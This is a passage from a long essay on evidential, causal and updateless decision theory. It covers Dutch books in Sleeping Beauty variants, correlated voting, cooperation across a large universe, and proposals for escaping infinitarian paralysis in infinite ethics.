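| Second bet on Tuesday | none | +9 | +9 | none |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. This rules out the last column and leaves three possibilities. In each, she wakes twice, once in a white room, so halfers and thirders agree that each has a probability of 1/3. The chance that there is no grey room is therefore 2/3. A causal agent expects the second bet to pay 2/3 × 33 = 22, which is less than its price, so she refuses. An evidential agent reasons that white and black play symmetrical roles, so if she accepts in a white room, she would surely accept in a black one too, and win 9 twice if there is no grey room.

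Accept: 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4

She accepts, and does the same in a black room, so she loses 2 for certain. Being a halfer doesn't help her, because halfers and thirders have the same beliefs here.

According to Conitzer, she judges her black-room choices from a biased sample. She counts the black rooms that come before or after a white one, where accepting makes money. But seeing white has ruled out a black room followed by a grey one, the only case in which accepting in a black room loses money. In advance, accepting the second bet whenever it comes up is worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3.

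Beauty could avoid this by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds that denial unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of some difference between the two sides. He adds that we can suppose a brain scan has shown Beauty that the colour of the room doesn't affect her decisions.

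Loss of memory isn't essential either. Another version has two Beauties who think alike, share a bank account and can't communicate. One wakes only if there is a white room and the other only if there is a black one, and together they lose money on the same bets. Conitzer is more cautious about this version, since it is less clear that two people are irrational for jointly losing money. But unlike the suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two Beauties want exactly the same thing, so it is hard to blame the loss on a conflict of interest.

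Christiano's agent avoids the loss because she does not update. She keeps all four columns, adds up the results of every choice that resembles hers, gets −3 and refuses. An evidential halfer loses because she excludes the worlds her evidence rules out, even though that is her only update. Switching from thirding to halfing is therefore not enough to answer Conitzer's argument, which he considers a serious blow to EDT. He allows that it may not affect cases in which a choice is evidence about a gene or a predictor rather than about other choices.

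In 2026, a participant in the online discussion of Christiano's case constructed a version in which the evidence is a proof. X is the claim that two independent statements, each with a probability of 1/2, are both true. Half of an agent's copies try to prove the first statement and half the second, and they succeed whenever their statement is true. The agent proves the first, so X now has a probability of 1/2. If X is true, all her copies have found proofs, but if it is false, only half of them have. An evidential agent who thinks that everyone with a proof will choose as she does therefore accepts odds of 2 to 1 on X, when even odds would be right. A bookie can offer her two bets, one before the proof and one after, that together lose her 30 cents if both statements are true and 10 cents if only hers is, and never leave her ahead.

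Another participant pointed out that this has the same structure as Conitzer's case with two Beauties. If the agent took her choice to be evidence only about copies who had proved the same statement, she would bet at even odds. Christiano's advice is harder to follow in this example, because an agent may be able to set aside what a calculator shows but can hardly set aside her own reasoning while deciding what to do.

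### Does the certain loss matter?

DiGiovanni defends evidential agents who update, and he answers these Dutch books the same way he defended buying the lottery ticket. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first of Briggs's bets. She may still lose money on it, but the loss is no longer certain. If she can't commit, she should judge the waking bet by what she believes when she wakes. He cites the philosopher Brian Hedden for the view that rationality concerns what a person should do at each moment, given her state at that moment. Hedden's *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012) had already argued against drawing conclusions about rational belief from how rational agents would behave over time.

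The defence is less convincing for Beauty than for someone who comes into existence in the middle of such a problem, because Beauty lives through Sunday and knows what the bookie will offer her. On Sunday, the waking bet is worth −$5 + 1.5ε to her. If she can't bind herself for free, she should be willing to pay almost $5 to keep the bookie away until Wednesday. An updateless agent wouldn't need to pay, because she can trust herself to refuse the bet. So Beauty's later choice costs her money on Sunday, whatever she thinks of it when she wakes.

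In Psy-Kosh's problem, suppose the ten people never had a chance to make an agreement, and first hear of the game when they learn whether they are deciders. By DiGiovanni's reasoning, an evidential decider should say "yea". But suppose she learns that many other groups are playing, each with its own coin, and that their deciders will answer as she does. In her own group, where she is 90% confident of tails, "yea" is worth $210 more than "nay". She has no such evidence about the other groups' coins, so "yea" is worth $150 less in each of those groups. With just two other groups, "yea" is worth $90 less overall, so she should say "nay" even though she has updated. DiGiovanni's defence therefore supports "yea" only when she cares about few or no other groups whose choices resemble hers. The calculator bet changes in the same way if her copies elsewhere are betting on many different statements.

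His other argument is that beliefs shouldn't depend on one's decision theory, and the same reasoning implies that they shouldn't depend on one's values. If losing bets were a reason not to update, an altruist who follows EDT should remain undecided about X, while an egoist with the same calculator should be almost certain. A critic compared combining SIA and EDT to mixing purple paint. You can add the red before or after the blue, but adding it both times spoils the colour. Likewise, Beauty's wakings can be counted in her beliefs or in her payoffs, but not in both. DiGiovanni replied that SIA is a view about what to believe and EDT a view about what to do, so they don't do the same job.

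A second paper by Conitzer, *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015), supports DiGiovanni on this point. It describes a game in which Beauty wakes three times, each time with no memory of the earlier awakenings, and presses Left or Right. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. If she assumes that her other two choices are the same, pressing Right now gets her $100 more than pressing Left, whether those two are both Left or both Right. A causal agent therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have got her $200.

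Conitzer then adds a coin that leads to this game 99% of the time. Otherwise, Beauty plays a game that pays $100 for each press of Left. A causal agent who swaps the two probabilities will press Left and earn $201 on average, compared with $99 for one who gets them right. Her probabilities are still wrong, so a larger payoff is not always a sign of better beliefs.

In the same paper, Conitzer proves that payoffs are more informative in what he calls additive games, where each choice adds its own amount to the total and doesn't affect how often Beauty wakes or what she knows when she does. In these games a causal thirder always maximises the payoff expected in advance, while a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. Briggs's bets and the bets in the coloured rooms are both additive, so a person convinced by SIA can keep her beliefs and avoid both Dutch books by giving up EDT. DiGiovanni wants to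 keep both SIA and EDT. The independence of belief from decision theory means only that we can't tell from the losses alone which of the two is to blame, not that he can keep both.

He also argues that refusing to update can lead to bad bets. God tosses a fair coin in front of ten people whose eyes are closed. On heads, he puts a red jacket on one of them at random, and on tails he puts one on each of them. Everyone in red can then take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails (stakes chosen for illustration). Suppose they are selfish, and none of them thinks her choice is much evidence about the others' choices. Someone in red who still gives heads a probability of 1/2 values the bet at +$2. But before the toss she had only one chance in twenty of winning the $5 and one in two of losing the $1, so a plan to take the bet if she got a red jacket was worth −$0.25. If she updates on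 her jacket, she gives heads a probability of 1/11 and refuses the bet.

This is a good objection to anyone who stops updating her beliefs but otherwise decides as before. Christiano's remedy removes one of two counts, but here a selfish agent whose choice is no evidence about anyone else's had only one count to begin with. An updateless agent isn't vulnerable to the objection, because she would value the plan at −$0.25 and refuse. But to do so, she has to evaluate the bet from a point of view that includes the 90% chance of having no red jacket if the coin lands heads, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to adopt that point of view once she can see what she is wearing.

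One commenter argued that agents who foresee these conflicts will modify themselves to stick to their earlier plans, and doubted that updating in this way could be correct if most later agents will have stopped doing it. DiGiovanni answered that he has no reason to copy those agents, because he has no predecessor who bound him, as they do. He agrees that anyone who can bind her future self should do so, based on what she believes when she binds it.

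*How to not do decision theory backwards*, an essay from March 2026, argues that it is backwards to use a verdict about what to do to justify a claim about how to make decisions, even when the verdict is only one consideration among many. The warning applies most clearly to people who reject a theory because they dislike what it recommends in one strange case. It has less force against Briggs's Dutch book, which doesn't depend on an outsider's verdict. Beauty herself judges on Sunday that she should refuse the waking bet, then accepts it on Monday, although she wants the same thing on both days and nothing unexpected has happened in between.

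## The voter: one choice among many similar ones

Sleeping Beauty can be sure that she would choose the same way at every waking. A voter's choice is much less closely linked to other voters' choices, but thousands or millions of people may decide roughly as she does. *Politics as charity* (Shulman 2010) describes Jane, a lover of imported cheese whose country is about to vote on a dairy tariff that would cost her $20,000. She estimates that a vote against it has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result.

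One vote: 0.000001 × $20,000 = $0.02

Voting takes an hour. If an hour of Jane's time is worth $10 (a made-up figure), voting leaves her $9.98 worse off on average, so a causal agent in her place would stay home.

### Ten thousand similar voters

Now suppose that Jane follows EDT and knows of 10,000 other people who decide much as she does. Her calculation needs several assumptions, with numbers again chosen for illustration:

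- All 10,000 would vote against the tariff if they voted at all.
- Each of them has a 55% chance of voting if she votes and a 45% chance if she stays at home. These are her probabilities after she has used everything else she knows.
- Her choice doesn't cause anyone else to vote, and it is no evidence about anyone outside the 10,000.
- Every extra vote raises the chance of defeating the tariff by one in a million. This is reasonable if she is unsure of the margin by far more than a thousand votes.
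- She cares only about her own money and time.

If she votes, she expects 1,000 more of the others to vote than if she stays at home, or 1,001 more votes in total counting her own.

Vote: 1,001 × 0.000001 × $20,000 − $10 = +$10.02

The payoff part is −$9.98, as it was for the causal agent, and the membership part is +$20. Jane is one of the same 10,001 people whatever she does, so the $20 comes entirely from what she expects the others to do.

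Her selfishness matters because she counts the benefit of a thousand extra votes but only her own hour of time. Suppose she cared equally about all 10,001 people, each of whom would lose $20,000. One vote would then be worth about $200 and cost $10, while 1,001 votes would be worth about $200,000 and cost about $10,000. The benefit is twenty times the cost either way, so she should vote whether or not she counts the correlation. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan similarly argue, without appealing to correlation, that concern for others makes it rational for a typical person to vote even in a large election.

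### Who belongs to the group

The gain depends on the number of similar voters multiplied by how much Jane's choice changes each one's chance of voting, and she has to guess both numbers.

| Other voters she counts | Change in each one's chance | Expected extra votes, with hers | Value before subtracting her $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1 | $0.02 |
| 100 very similar people | 50 points | 51 | $1.02 |
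| 10,000 similar people | 10 points | 1,001 | $20.02 |
| 1,000,000 slightly similar people | 1 point | 10,001 | $200.02 |

The largest group adds the most, although she knows the least about its correlation with her. If the change in the last row were a hundredth of a point instead of one point, the $200.02 would fall to $2.02. A commenter on *rationality of voting in elections* considers such estimates hopeless in practice and prefers to multiply the chance of casting the deciding vote by the stakes.

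In principle, an evidential agent can add up the change in probability for every voter, however small, so she doesn't have to decide who is in the group. A follower of logical decision theory has to say which other people are running her decision procedure. *rationality of voting in elections* lists this among the theory's open questions. Her decision to vote at all may be linked to the decisions of many more people than her choice of candidate is. If she votes because of an argument in decision theory, her group may be tiny, since few people have heard the argument. But the argument may only remove an obstacle to thinking "what if everyone like me stayed at home?", in which case her group includes the many people who already think that way.

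*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024) argues that real voters are similar enough for the correlation to matter, because people tend to vote like the demographic groups they identify with. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a graduate in a big city already knows that she is one and can predict how such people vote before she decides. As in the tickle defence, she learns something new about them from her choice only if it reflects something she didn't already know, such as how much this year's campaign moves people like her. The paper also cites psychological research in which people estimated how common a response was more accurately after saying how they would respond themselves. This is better evidence, since it suggests that they learned something new from their own responses. The students in Quattrone and Tversky's voting study seem to have treated their choices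 as this kind of information.

By election day, though, a voter usually knows how many people like her voted last time. *rationality of voting in elections* compares this knowledge to seeing inside Newcomb's box, and therefore argues that EDT would assign little extra value to voting. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* replies that past results can also reveal a correlation, for example if a voter discovers that she has always backed the winner. The comparison with Newcomb's box would be exact if she knew how people were voting this year. Past results don't tell her that, so her choice still gives her some evidence about it, though less than it would without them.

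The correlation can matter even to an altruist whose own vote almost certainly won't affect the result. In 2020, forecasters gave Joe Biden well over a 99% chance of winning New Jersey, so a causal agent there had hardly any reason to vote for him, however much she cared about the country. According to *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, an evidential agent could still have a good reason, because her vote was evidence about how similar people would vote in states where the result was open.

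### When opponents reason the same way

So far, we have assumed that Jane's choice gives no evidence about people who support the tariff. In an online discussion of correlated voting, one participant imagined a Democrat who expects that if he votes, a thousand other Democrats and a thousand Republicans will too. Those two thousand votes cancel out, so why should he vote?

Another participant objected that nobody has reason to expect an exact balance. The reply was that the expected gain is zero even without one if the Democrat has no idea which side his choice favours, because a given advantage for the Republicans is then as likely as the same advantage for the Democrats. A better answer is that he does have some idea, because he resembles other Democrats more than he resembles Republicans, so his choice should be better evidence about Democrats.

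How much better depends on why he might stay at home. If Barack Obama doesn't inspire him, that is mainly evidence about other Democrats. If he dislikes going out in the rain, that may be equally good evidence about voters in both parties. One participant pointed out that most real decisions combine the two, since the voter is asking whether Obama inspires him enough to go out in the rain. A critic agreed that this favours the voter's party but expected the difference to be small.

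A small difference wouldn't be enough for Jane. Suppose 10,000 supporters of the tariff also decide somewhat as she does, and her choice still changes the chance of voting by 10 percentage points for each person on her own side.

| Change for each person on the other side | Net extra votes | Value of voting, after her $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1,001 | +$10.02 |
| 5 points | 501 | +$0.02 |
| 9 points | 101 | −$7.98 |
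| 10 points | 1 | −$9.98 |

She should vote only if her choice is about twice as good evidence about her own side as about the other. That is plausible in her case, because well-organised dairy farmers with a lot of money at stake probably don't decide the way a cheese lover does. It is less plausible for two large parties whose supporters are following the same campaign.

The other side could even gain more votes than Jane's. If it had 12,000 similar voters and the change were 10 points for everyone, Jane's vote would be evidence of a net loss of 199 votes, and under EDT she should stay at home even if voting took no time. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* accepts that in a case like this, a member of a minority should abstain because her abstention is evidence that a larger number of her opponents will abstain. It also accepts that someone who votes almost at random and has always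 backed the loser may have to vote for the worse candidate, but adds that few people can be in that position, because most people can't choose the opposite of what most others choose.

### Cooperation across a large universe

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld argues that conditions on Earth rarely favour this kind of reasoning. We usually have other evidence about what people will do, such as polls, so we learn little more from our own choices. But we have no such evidence about distant civilisations. If the universe is large enough, some of their inhabitants probably think about these choices much as we do, although no signal will ever pass between us.

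Oesterheld begins with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each send in a letter, C or D, without consulting one another. Anyone who sends C gives each of the other players $2, and anyone who sends D gets $5. Each player gets $5 if all send D and $38 if all send C. A causal agent sends D, but an evidential agent sends C if doing so raises each other player's chance of sending C by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

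In another version, a postal worker who can predict the replies almost perfectly tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will send D. The player's own choice is then almost no evidence about theirs, so she sends D too. The other players have heard similar predictions and reason the same way, so the predictions come true.

Oesterheld applies this to the universe by imagining someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can either reduce suffering by 1 more unit or produce 100 units of what other, distant agents want, such as a society that makes interesting art. Far away, an agent who cares about art has nearly run out of ways to make her world more interesting, but could relieve a lot of suffering with little effort. If the first agent's decision to help is evidence that the second will help too, helping may be the better way to reduce suffering.

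An example shows why the size of the universe matters. Suppose there are equally many suffering reducers and art lovers, and everyone who helps gives up 1 unit of what her own group values to provide 100 units of what the other group values. Suppose also that the agent's decision to help raises every other person's chance of helping by 0.1 percentage points.

| Others of each type | Units her own aim loses | Units her own aim gains |
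|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001 | 100,000 |

The losses include what other suffering reducers give up by helping. With only ten others of each type, she should pursue her own aim. With a million of each, the unit she gives up hardly matters, and she should help unless her choice is about a hundred times better evidence about people who share her aim than about people who don't. The whole benefit comes from her correlation with people who want something else, although that kind of correlation weakened Jane's case for voting.

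Oesterheld thinks a cooperator can have reason to help people who can't help her. It is enough that her choice is evidence about what others who can help her will do. But both groups must care about what happens in distant places, so the argument gives no reason to help an egoist or to expect help from one. She also has to guess the values of the people she is helping. Oesterheld suggests that everyone should maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' values. He also suggests that people on Earth should promote moral reflection and cooperation, and try to ensure that future superintelligent AIs cooperate in this way.

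Defenders have since answered some common objections. One is that acting on the argument means gambling on tiny probabilities. They reply that if someone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correlated with each of a vast number of agents, and those chances are partly independent, she can be almost sure of being correlated with many of them. They concede that this fails if she is probably correlated with no one and has only a small chance of being correlated with everyone, which is how someone nearly certain of CDT might see her position. Another objection is that we can't predict what our choices indicate about strange and distant beings. Defenders answer that people who ignore the argument can't predict what their choices indicate either.

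It is harder to say what counts as helping when distant agents have entirely different options. Defenders propose that everyone adopt a general policy of benefiting the values of all who adopt it, but they call this only their best guess. They also know of unpublished arguments that the problem makes the whole idea irrelevant. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, models the problem as bargaining between agents who are unsure of one another's values and circumstances. Such agents might all settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains over having no agreement, but some could occasionally do better by leaving and cooperating only among themselves. Treutlein also leaves open what each agent would do by default, so it is unclear what counts as a gain.

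Knowledge can also get in the way, as it did with the postal worker. If a distant superintelligence already knows everything we do, its own choices are no evidence to it about ours, so it has no reason of this kind to help us. (An infinite universe raises further problems.)

### Finding out who is correlated

In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden asks when an evidential agent who is unsure whether others reason as she does should pay to find out. He assumes that the others can't observe or predict her choice, so her choice matters to her only as evidence about what similar agents do.

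In one of his examples, two people can each pay $1 to send the other $3. A test would show both of them how strongly their choices are correlated. If the test is positive, one person's paying raises the other's chance of paying by 50 percentage points, and if it is negative, by 10. Suppose the two results are equally likely.

Pay after a positive test: 0.5 × $3 − $1 = +$0.50

Pay after a negative test: 0.1 × $3 − $1 = −$0.70

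Pay without testing: 0.5 × $0.50 − 0.5 × $0.70 = −$0.10

Test, and pay only if it is positive: 0.5 × $0.50 = +$0.25, minus the cost of the test

Neither should pay without the test. Each expects to gain 25 cents with it, so each should take it at any price below that. The average correlation is 30 points both before and after the test.

The advice is stranger when the correlations aren't mutual. Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks her choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob thinks his is evidence about Carol's, and Carol thinks hers is evidence about Alice's. None of them sees any correlation in the other direction. Alice should send money to Carol, not to Bob, because Carol's choice is evidence about Alice's. If Alice sends money to the person whose choice is evidence about hers, that is evidence that Bob will do the same, and for Bob that person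 is Alice.

Now suppose that each of the three correlations has an independent 50% chance of being perfect and is otherwise absent. Alice can pay 10 cents to check any one of them, and the others can do the same.

| Alice's policy | Expected payment to Carol | Expected receipt from Bob | Net gain after any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Send only if her choice is evidence about Bob's | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
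| Send only if Carol's choice is evidence about hers | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

In the second row, Bob follows the corresponding policy and often keeps his money because he is not correlated with Carol. In the third row, he checks whether Alice's choice is evidence about his, and sends her the money if it is. So Alice should investigate who is correlated with her as Carol is, and has no separate reason to ask whether she is correlated with Bob. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and is still puzzled by it, though he finds it reassuring that the advice is ordinary when the correlations are mutual.

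Jane's case is closer to the mutual one. A cheap survey of how other cheese lovers make up their minds could help her decide whether to vote. Once she has seen a reliable forecast of how many of them will vote, though, her vote is worth only two cents to her and she will stay at home. If people like her tend to make the same choice about looking at the forecast, her looking is evidence that they will look and stay at home too. With the original numbers, she should therefore pay up to about $10 to avoid seeing it.

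Finnveden argues that an evidential agent wants her later self to help the people she is correlated with now, but that her later self will want to help whoever she is correlated with then. Unless she can bind her later self, she may avoid information that would change who she is correlated with.

### Paying for a weaker signal

Isaacs and Levinstein's main objection to EDT concerns someone who pays to make a signal less informative when no later choice depends on it. They think that paying not to learn what is in Newcomb's opaque box may also be a problem, but a less serious one, because the agent at least prevents a later choice that she now expects to be worse. Jane has the same excuse for avoiding the forecast.

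John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First they show him one light in each of two rounds, and erase his memory of the first round before the second. Each light is either red or green, and the probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to guarantee that any later light will be red too. He is certain that he would make the same choice every time he saw red. A second coin determines which round's light is bright and which is dim, so he never has the same experience twice, and halfers and thirders agree on the probabilities.

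John sees a dim red light, which could belong to either round.

| | Chance of a dim red light on heads | Chance of a dim red light on tails | Credence in torture after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He doesn't pay | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| He pays | 14.5% | 94.5% | 86.7% |

If he is someone who pays, some red lights in the second round appear only because he paid in the first. Red is then more common whichever way the coin landed, so it is weaker evidence of torture. If torture is as bad for him as losing $1 million, the 3.3-point drop in its probability is worth about $33,000 to an evidential agent, so he pays the dollar. Yet the captors torture half of both those who pay and those who don't.

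His payment can't change the light he is looking at, but he pays because paying is evidence that he also paid in an earlier round, which would make this light meaningless. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people of coming migraines and, for an extra fee, also sends false warnings at random. Even EDT wouldn't recommend paying for future false warnings, but someone who had just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had paid for them in the past.

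The tickle defence doesn't help, because the second light depends on whether John paid, not on any inclination he could notice beforehand. Evidential theorists also can't point to the results, as they do when one-boxers end up richer. People who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, and they have less money.

John's group is himself in the two rounds, so the case resembles Conitzer's coloured rooms. He updates on seeing the red light, then treats his choice as evidence about what he did or will do on another occasion. An evidential agent who didn't update would compare the two policies using what she knew before the first light, find a 50% chance of torture under both, and keep her money. In Jane's situation she could still vote, because the 1,000 extra votes Jane expects don't depend on any such signal.

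## Infinitely many people: changing the share who are satisfied

The case for cooperating with distant civilisations gets stronger as the universe gets larger, but an infinite universe creates a problem. Infinitely many people are then happy and infinitely many are miserable, so it is hard to say how anyone could make things better or worse overall. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, calls this problem infinitarian paralysis. He thinks we probably face it, because current cosmology suggests that the universe is infinite. One proposed solution is to count what every similar agent does, which a causal agent has no reason to do.

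### Infinitarian paralysis

The problem affects any theory that measures how good the world is by adding up the value of the lives in it. In a finite universe, saving a million people adds a million lives' worth of value, however many other people there are. In an infinite universe, the total is already infinite, so adding a finite amount doesn't make it larger.

Often there isn't even a total to add to. Suppose that infinitely many lives are worth +1 and infinitely many are worth −1. If we add them up in groups of two good lives and one bad one, each group comes to +1 and the sum grows forever, but we can also count everyone in groups of one good life and two bad ones, and then the sum falls forever. Averages don't help, because a finite improvement spread over infinitely many people comes to zero. So it seems to make no difference whether we end a famine or start one, and Bostrom thinks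 we have to change or abandon any theory that implies this.

A natural reply is that an agent should count only the difference she makes. Carlsmith's *On infinite ethics* (2022) puts this as "Size of drop, not size of bucket". Raising ten people's welfare from 1 to 2 adds 10, whatever happens elsewhere. Bostrom objects that people would then have a duty to do good even when it doesn't make the world better. This objection seems weak, since the ten people are better off. He also objects that the agent should give some probability to current physics being wrong and her act affecting infinitely many people, which would make the expected difference undefined.

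That difficulty is harder for an evidential agent to avoid, because it arises for her even without unusual physics. If infinitely many people choose as she does, then, as Carlsmith says, she should expect infinitely many arms to move whenever she moves hers. Likewise, getting a paper cut gives her evidence of an infinite amount of pain.

### A newcomer who could be anyone

Chantiel, in *A system of infinite ethics*, an essay on LessWrong, tries to turn these correlations into a solution. Imagine a newcomer who knows which universe she will be born into, but not who she will be. Her satisfaction with her life will be somewhere between 0 and 1. The value of the universe is the satisfaction she should expect:

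V = Σ P(s | she is some agent in this universe) · (expected satisfaction in s)

Here s is a situation she might be born into, such as living on an Earth-like planet near someone who has a particular character and faces a particular choice. V always lies between 0 and 1, so no universe is infinitely better than one whose value is positive.

Suppose the chooser can carry out a project that raises average satisfaction in her own region by 0.1. All regions have equal populations, and one region in a billion contains someone so similar to her that they will make the same choice.

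| Number of regions | Change in V from her region alone | Change in V from all the similar choosers' regions |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁻³¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Infinitely many | 0 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The middle column shrinks towards zero because her region becomes a smaller and smaller part of the whole. The last column stays the same because similar choosers become more numerous as the universe grows:

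10⁻⁹ × 0.1 = 10⁻¹⁰

If we group universes by what the other similar choosers do, then in the infinite case the payoff part of her decision is zero and the membership part is the full 10⁻¹⁰.

This number's small size doesn't matter as long as the values of her other options are multiplied by the same billionth. One of Chantiel's defenders in the comments says they are, but that is true only if each option is equally good evidence about what similar people choose. An eccentric project that would raise satisfaction by 0.2, but that similar people would choose in only one region in ten billion, is worth 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

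Chantiel says a causal agent who uses this system is paralysed. In fact, she is paralysed only if she is certain that the universe is infinite. Suppose she gives one chance in a million to her region being the only inhabited one. The project would then raise V by 0.1, so its expected value is

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷

This is a thousand times the acausal effect, so it would dominate an evidential agent's calculation too. V works like an average, and each person affects it more in a small universe.

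Bostrom considers a similar way out of paralysis, in which people focus on the possibility that the universe is finite because their acts would matter in that case. He doubts that the wrongness of genocide could "dangle on such a dainty thread". The correlated choosers at least give an evidential agent a reason to act that would still hold if the universe were proved infinite.

### Is the change a real number?

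In the comments, a reader called Slider argues that the change in V is infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The two discuss an example in which people in one group get one slice of cake each and people in another get two. Someone then joins the one-slice group, and Slider asks how much narrower that group's slices must become to keep the newcomer's expected amount of cake the same.

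Chantiel answers that if literally one more person gets cake, nothing changes. But if the chooser adds someone to the group, similar choosers elsewhere do the same, and the probability p of being in that group rises by some amount ε. If the old slices had width 1, the new width u must satisfy

p × 1 = (p + ε) × u, so u = p / (p + ε)

For example, let p be 0.001, and suppose that one region in a billion adds one person for every million inhabitants. Then ε is 10⁻¹⁵, and a slice 3 cm wide must lose about 3 × 10⁻¹² cm. Slider replies that ε is smaller than any real number, so no real number can express the difference between u and 1.

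Slider mainly argues that we must treat the numerator and denominator of the fraction alike. If we count the people the similar choosers add, we must also count everyone who lives around those choosers, and there are infinitely many of them as well. Chantiel mainly argues that the situation "someone near a person just like this chooser" has a finite description and nothing rules it out, so the newcomer must have a positive probability of being in it.

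Neither argument is decisive, because infinitely many similar choosers may or may not make up a positive share of the population. If there is one in every billion regions, their share is a billionth however far we look, and ε is positive. But if we number the regions and similar choosers appear only in regions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, there are still infinitely many of them, yet the first billion regions contain only about thirty, and their share falls towards zero as we look further. Chantiel must therefore assume that similar choosers appear at a steady rate. That is reasonable if the universe is much the same everywhere, and Slider gives no reason to doubt it.

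Slider also points out that a finite description doesn't guarantee a positive probability. "The dart hits the exact centre" is a short description, but the event has probability zero in the usual mathematical models of throwing darts. Chantiel can answer that there are only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers, so each can be given a positive probability and the total can still be 1. But this is a choice about how to assign probabilities, and finite length alone doesn't require it.

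The choice is also awkward for Chantiel, because if some finite description fits exactly one person, that person gets a positive probability, and a causal agent can raise V by helping her. Chantiel accepts something close to this when discussing a universe with a single unhappy inhabitant. A causal agent is therefore unable to raise V only if every finite description fits infinitely many people, and we then need a way to say how the people who fit a description fare overall.

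This is easy if all the similar choosers do the same thing and it always has the same result, because everyone who fits the description then fares equally well. It is harder if the choosers are only partly alike. Suppose each of the others independently has a 55% chance of carrying out the project if she does and a 45% chance if she doesn't. Either way, infinitely many will carry it out and infinitely many won't. Her choice makes a difference to V only if we can meaningfully compare the shares of an infinite population that carry out the project in each case.

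### Reordering the population

Another commenter, gjm, denies that it does. In one universe, a biased coin gives each of infinitely many people a 99.9% chance of being happy. In another, it gives each a 99.9% chance of being unhappy. Both universes will almost certainly contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy people. If we list the people in either universe by repeating 999 happy people and then one unhappy person, the universe looks 99.9% happy. If we repeat one happy person and then 999 unhappy people, the same universe looks 0.1% happy. Both lists can include everybody because we never run out of either kind.

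We can't settle the matter by picking someone at random, because we can't give infinitely many people an equal chance. The probabilities have to add up to 1, but they would add up to more than 1 if each person had the same positive probability, and to zero if each had a probability of zero. SSA has the same difficulty when the reference class is infinite. Armstrong's theory may avoid it, since *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) says the theory works as usual with infinitely many observers if their utilities are bounded. But an agent who uses his theory must already know how much she values each possible universe, which is what Chantiel and gjm disagree about.

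Fixing the order of the list isn't always enough. In another of gjm's examples, a machine makes 1 happy person, then 1 unhappy person, then 2 happy, 6 unhappy, 24 happy, 120 unhappy, and so on. From the fourth batch on, each batch is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

| People made so far | Share who are happy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 34 | 79% |
| 154 | 18% |
| 874 | 85% |
| 5,914 | 13% |

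The share of people who are happy never converges. Chantiel tentatively answers that the newcomer should give herself a 50% chance of being happy, because she has no idea whether she will arrive in a happy batch or an unhappy one.

Chantiel's general reply is that the newcomer spreads her probability over descriptions of situations, perhaps giving more to the simpler ones, so she doesn't have to pick a person. Once gjm understood this, he accepted that the system does roughly what Chantiel says and withdrew many of his objections. He still worried that people who are easier to describe would count for more.

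This worry is serious because the newcomer's chance of being happy depends on how we weight people. If we describe the people in the machine's universe by their place in the queue and make each count half as much as the one before, she has a 69% chance of being happy. If each counts a quarter as much, she has an 81% chance. The weights can also change what someone should do. Suppose each extra binary digit in a description halves its probability. Then raising satisfaction by 0.1 for people whose situation takes 100 digits to describe is better than raising it by 0.3 for people whose situation takes 102, because the first group gets four times the weight. Chantiel suggests giving everyone in an environment equal weight, but only for environments with finitely many people.

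Chantiel uses probabilities to compare the two coin universes. If a random number generator with finitely many internal states determines how people's lives go, and 99.9% of those states produce a happy life, a newcomer who doesn't know the state should be 99.9% confident of being happy. gjm objects that nobody knows such details about the real universe, and that the argument describes what the generator might do, not how happy the people it made are. But someone about to be born would have good reason to prefer the first coin. Chantiel also accepts that two universes with the same number of people at every level of happiness can differ in value because of how those people are arranged.

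Carlsmith's essay gives a reason to think this admission isn't fatal. Suppose every fourth person in an infinite line has a good life, and we can change this to every second person. Infinitely many people would be better off and nobody worse off, so the change seems clearly good. Yet we could pair each person in the old world with someone equally happy in the new one, leaving nobody unpaired in either world. If worlds that can be paired this way are always equally good, the change achieves nothing. gjm's objection depends on that principle, and anyone who wants to help infinitely many people without making anyone worse off has to reject it. Carlsmith thinks rejecting it is the more popular option, although he still finds the principle appealing.

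An evidential agent can use this to escape paralysis without working out any shares, provided that her act and the similar acts elsewhere harm nobody. But most good deeds require giving something up. In Carlsmith's example, she can spend $5,000 on saving a life or on a family holiday. If she donates, she should expect infinitely many lives saved and infinitely many holidays lost. The natural way to compare them is to match each lost holiday with the life saved in its place, which makes donating look worthwhile. But someone could also match a thousand lost holidays with each life saved without running out of either. To rule out the second matching, she has to give weight to who gave up what for whom, or to where they live.

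### Choosing for every copy

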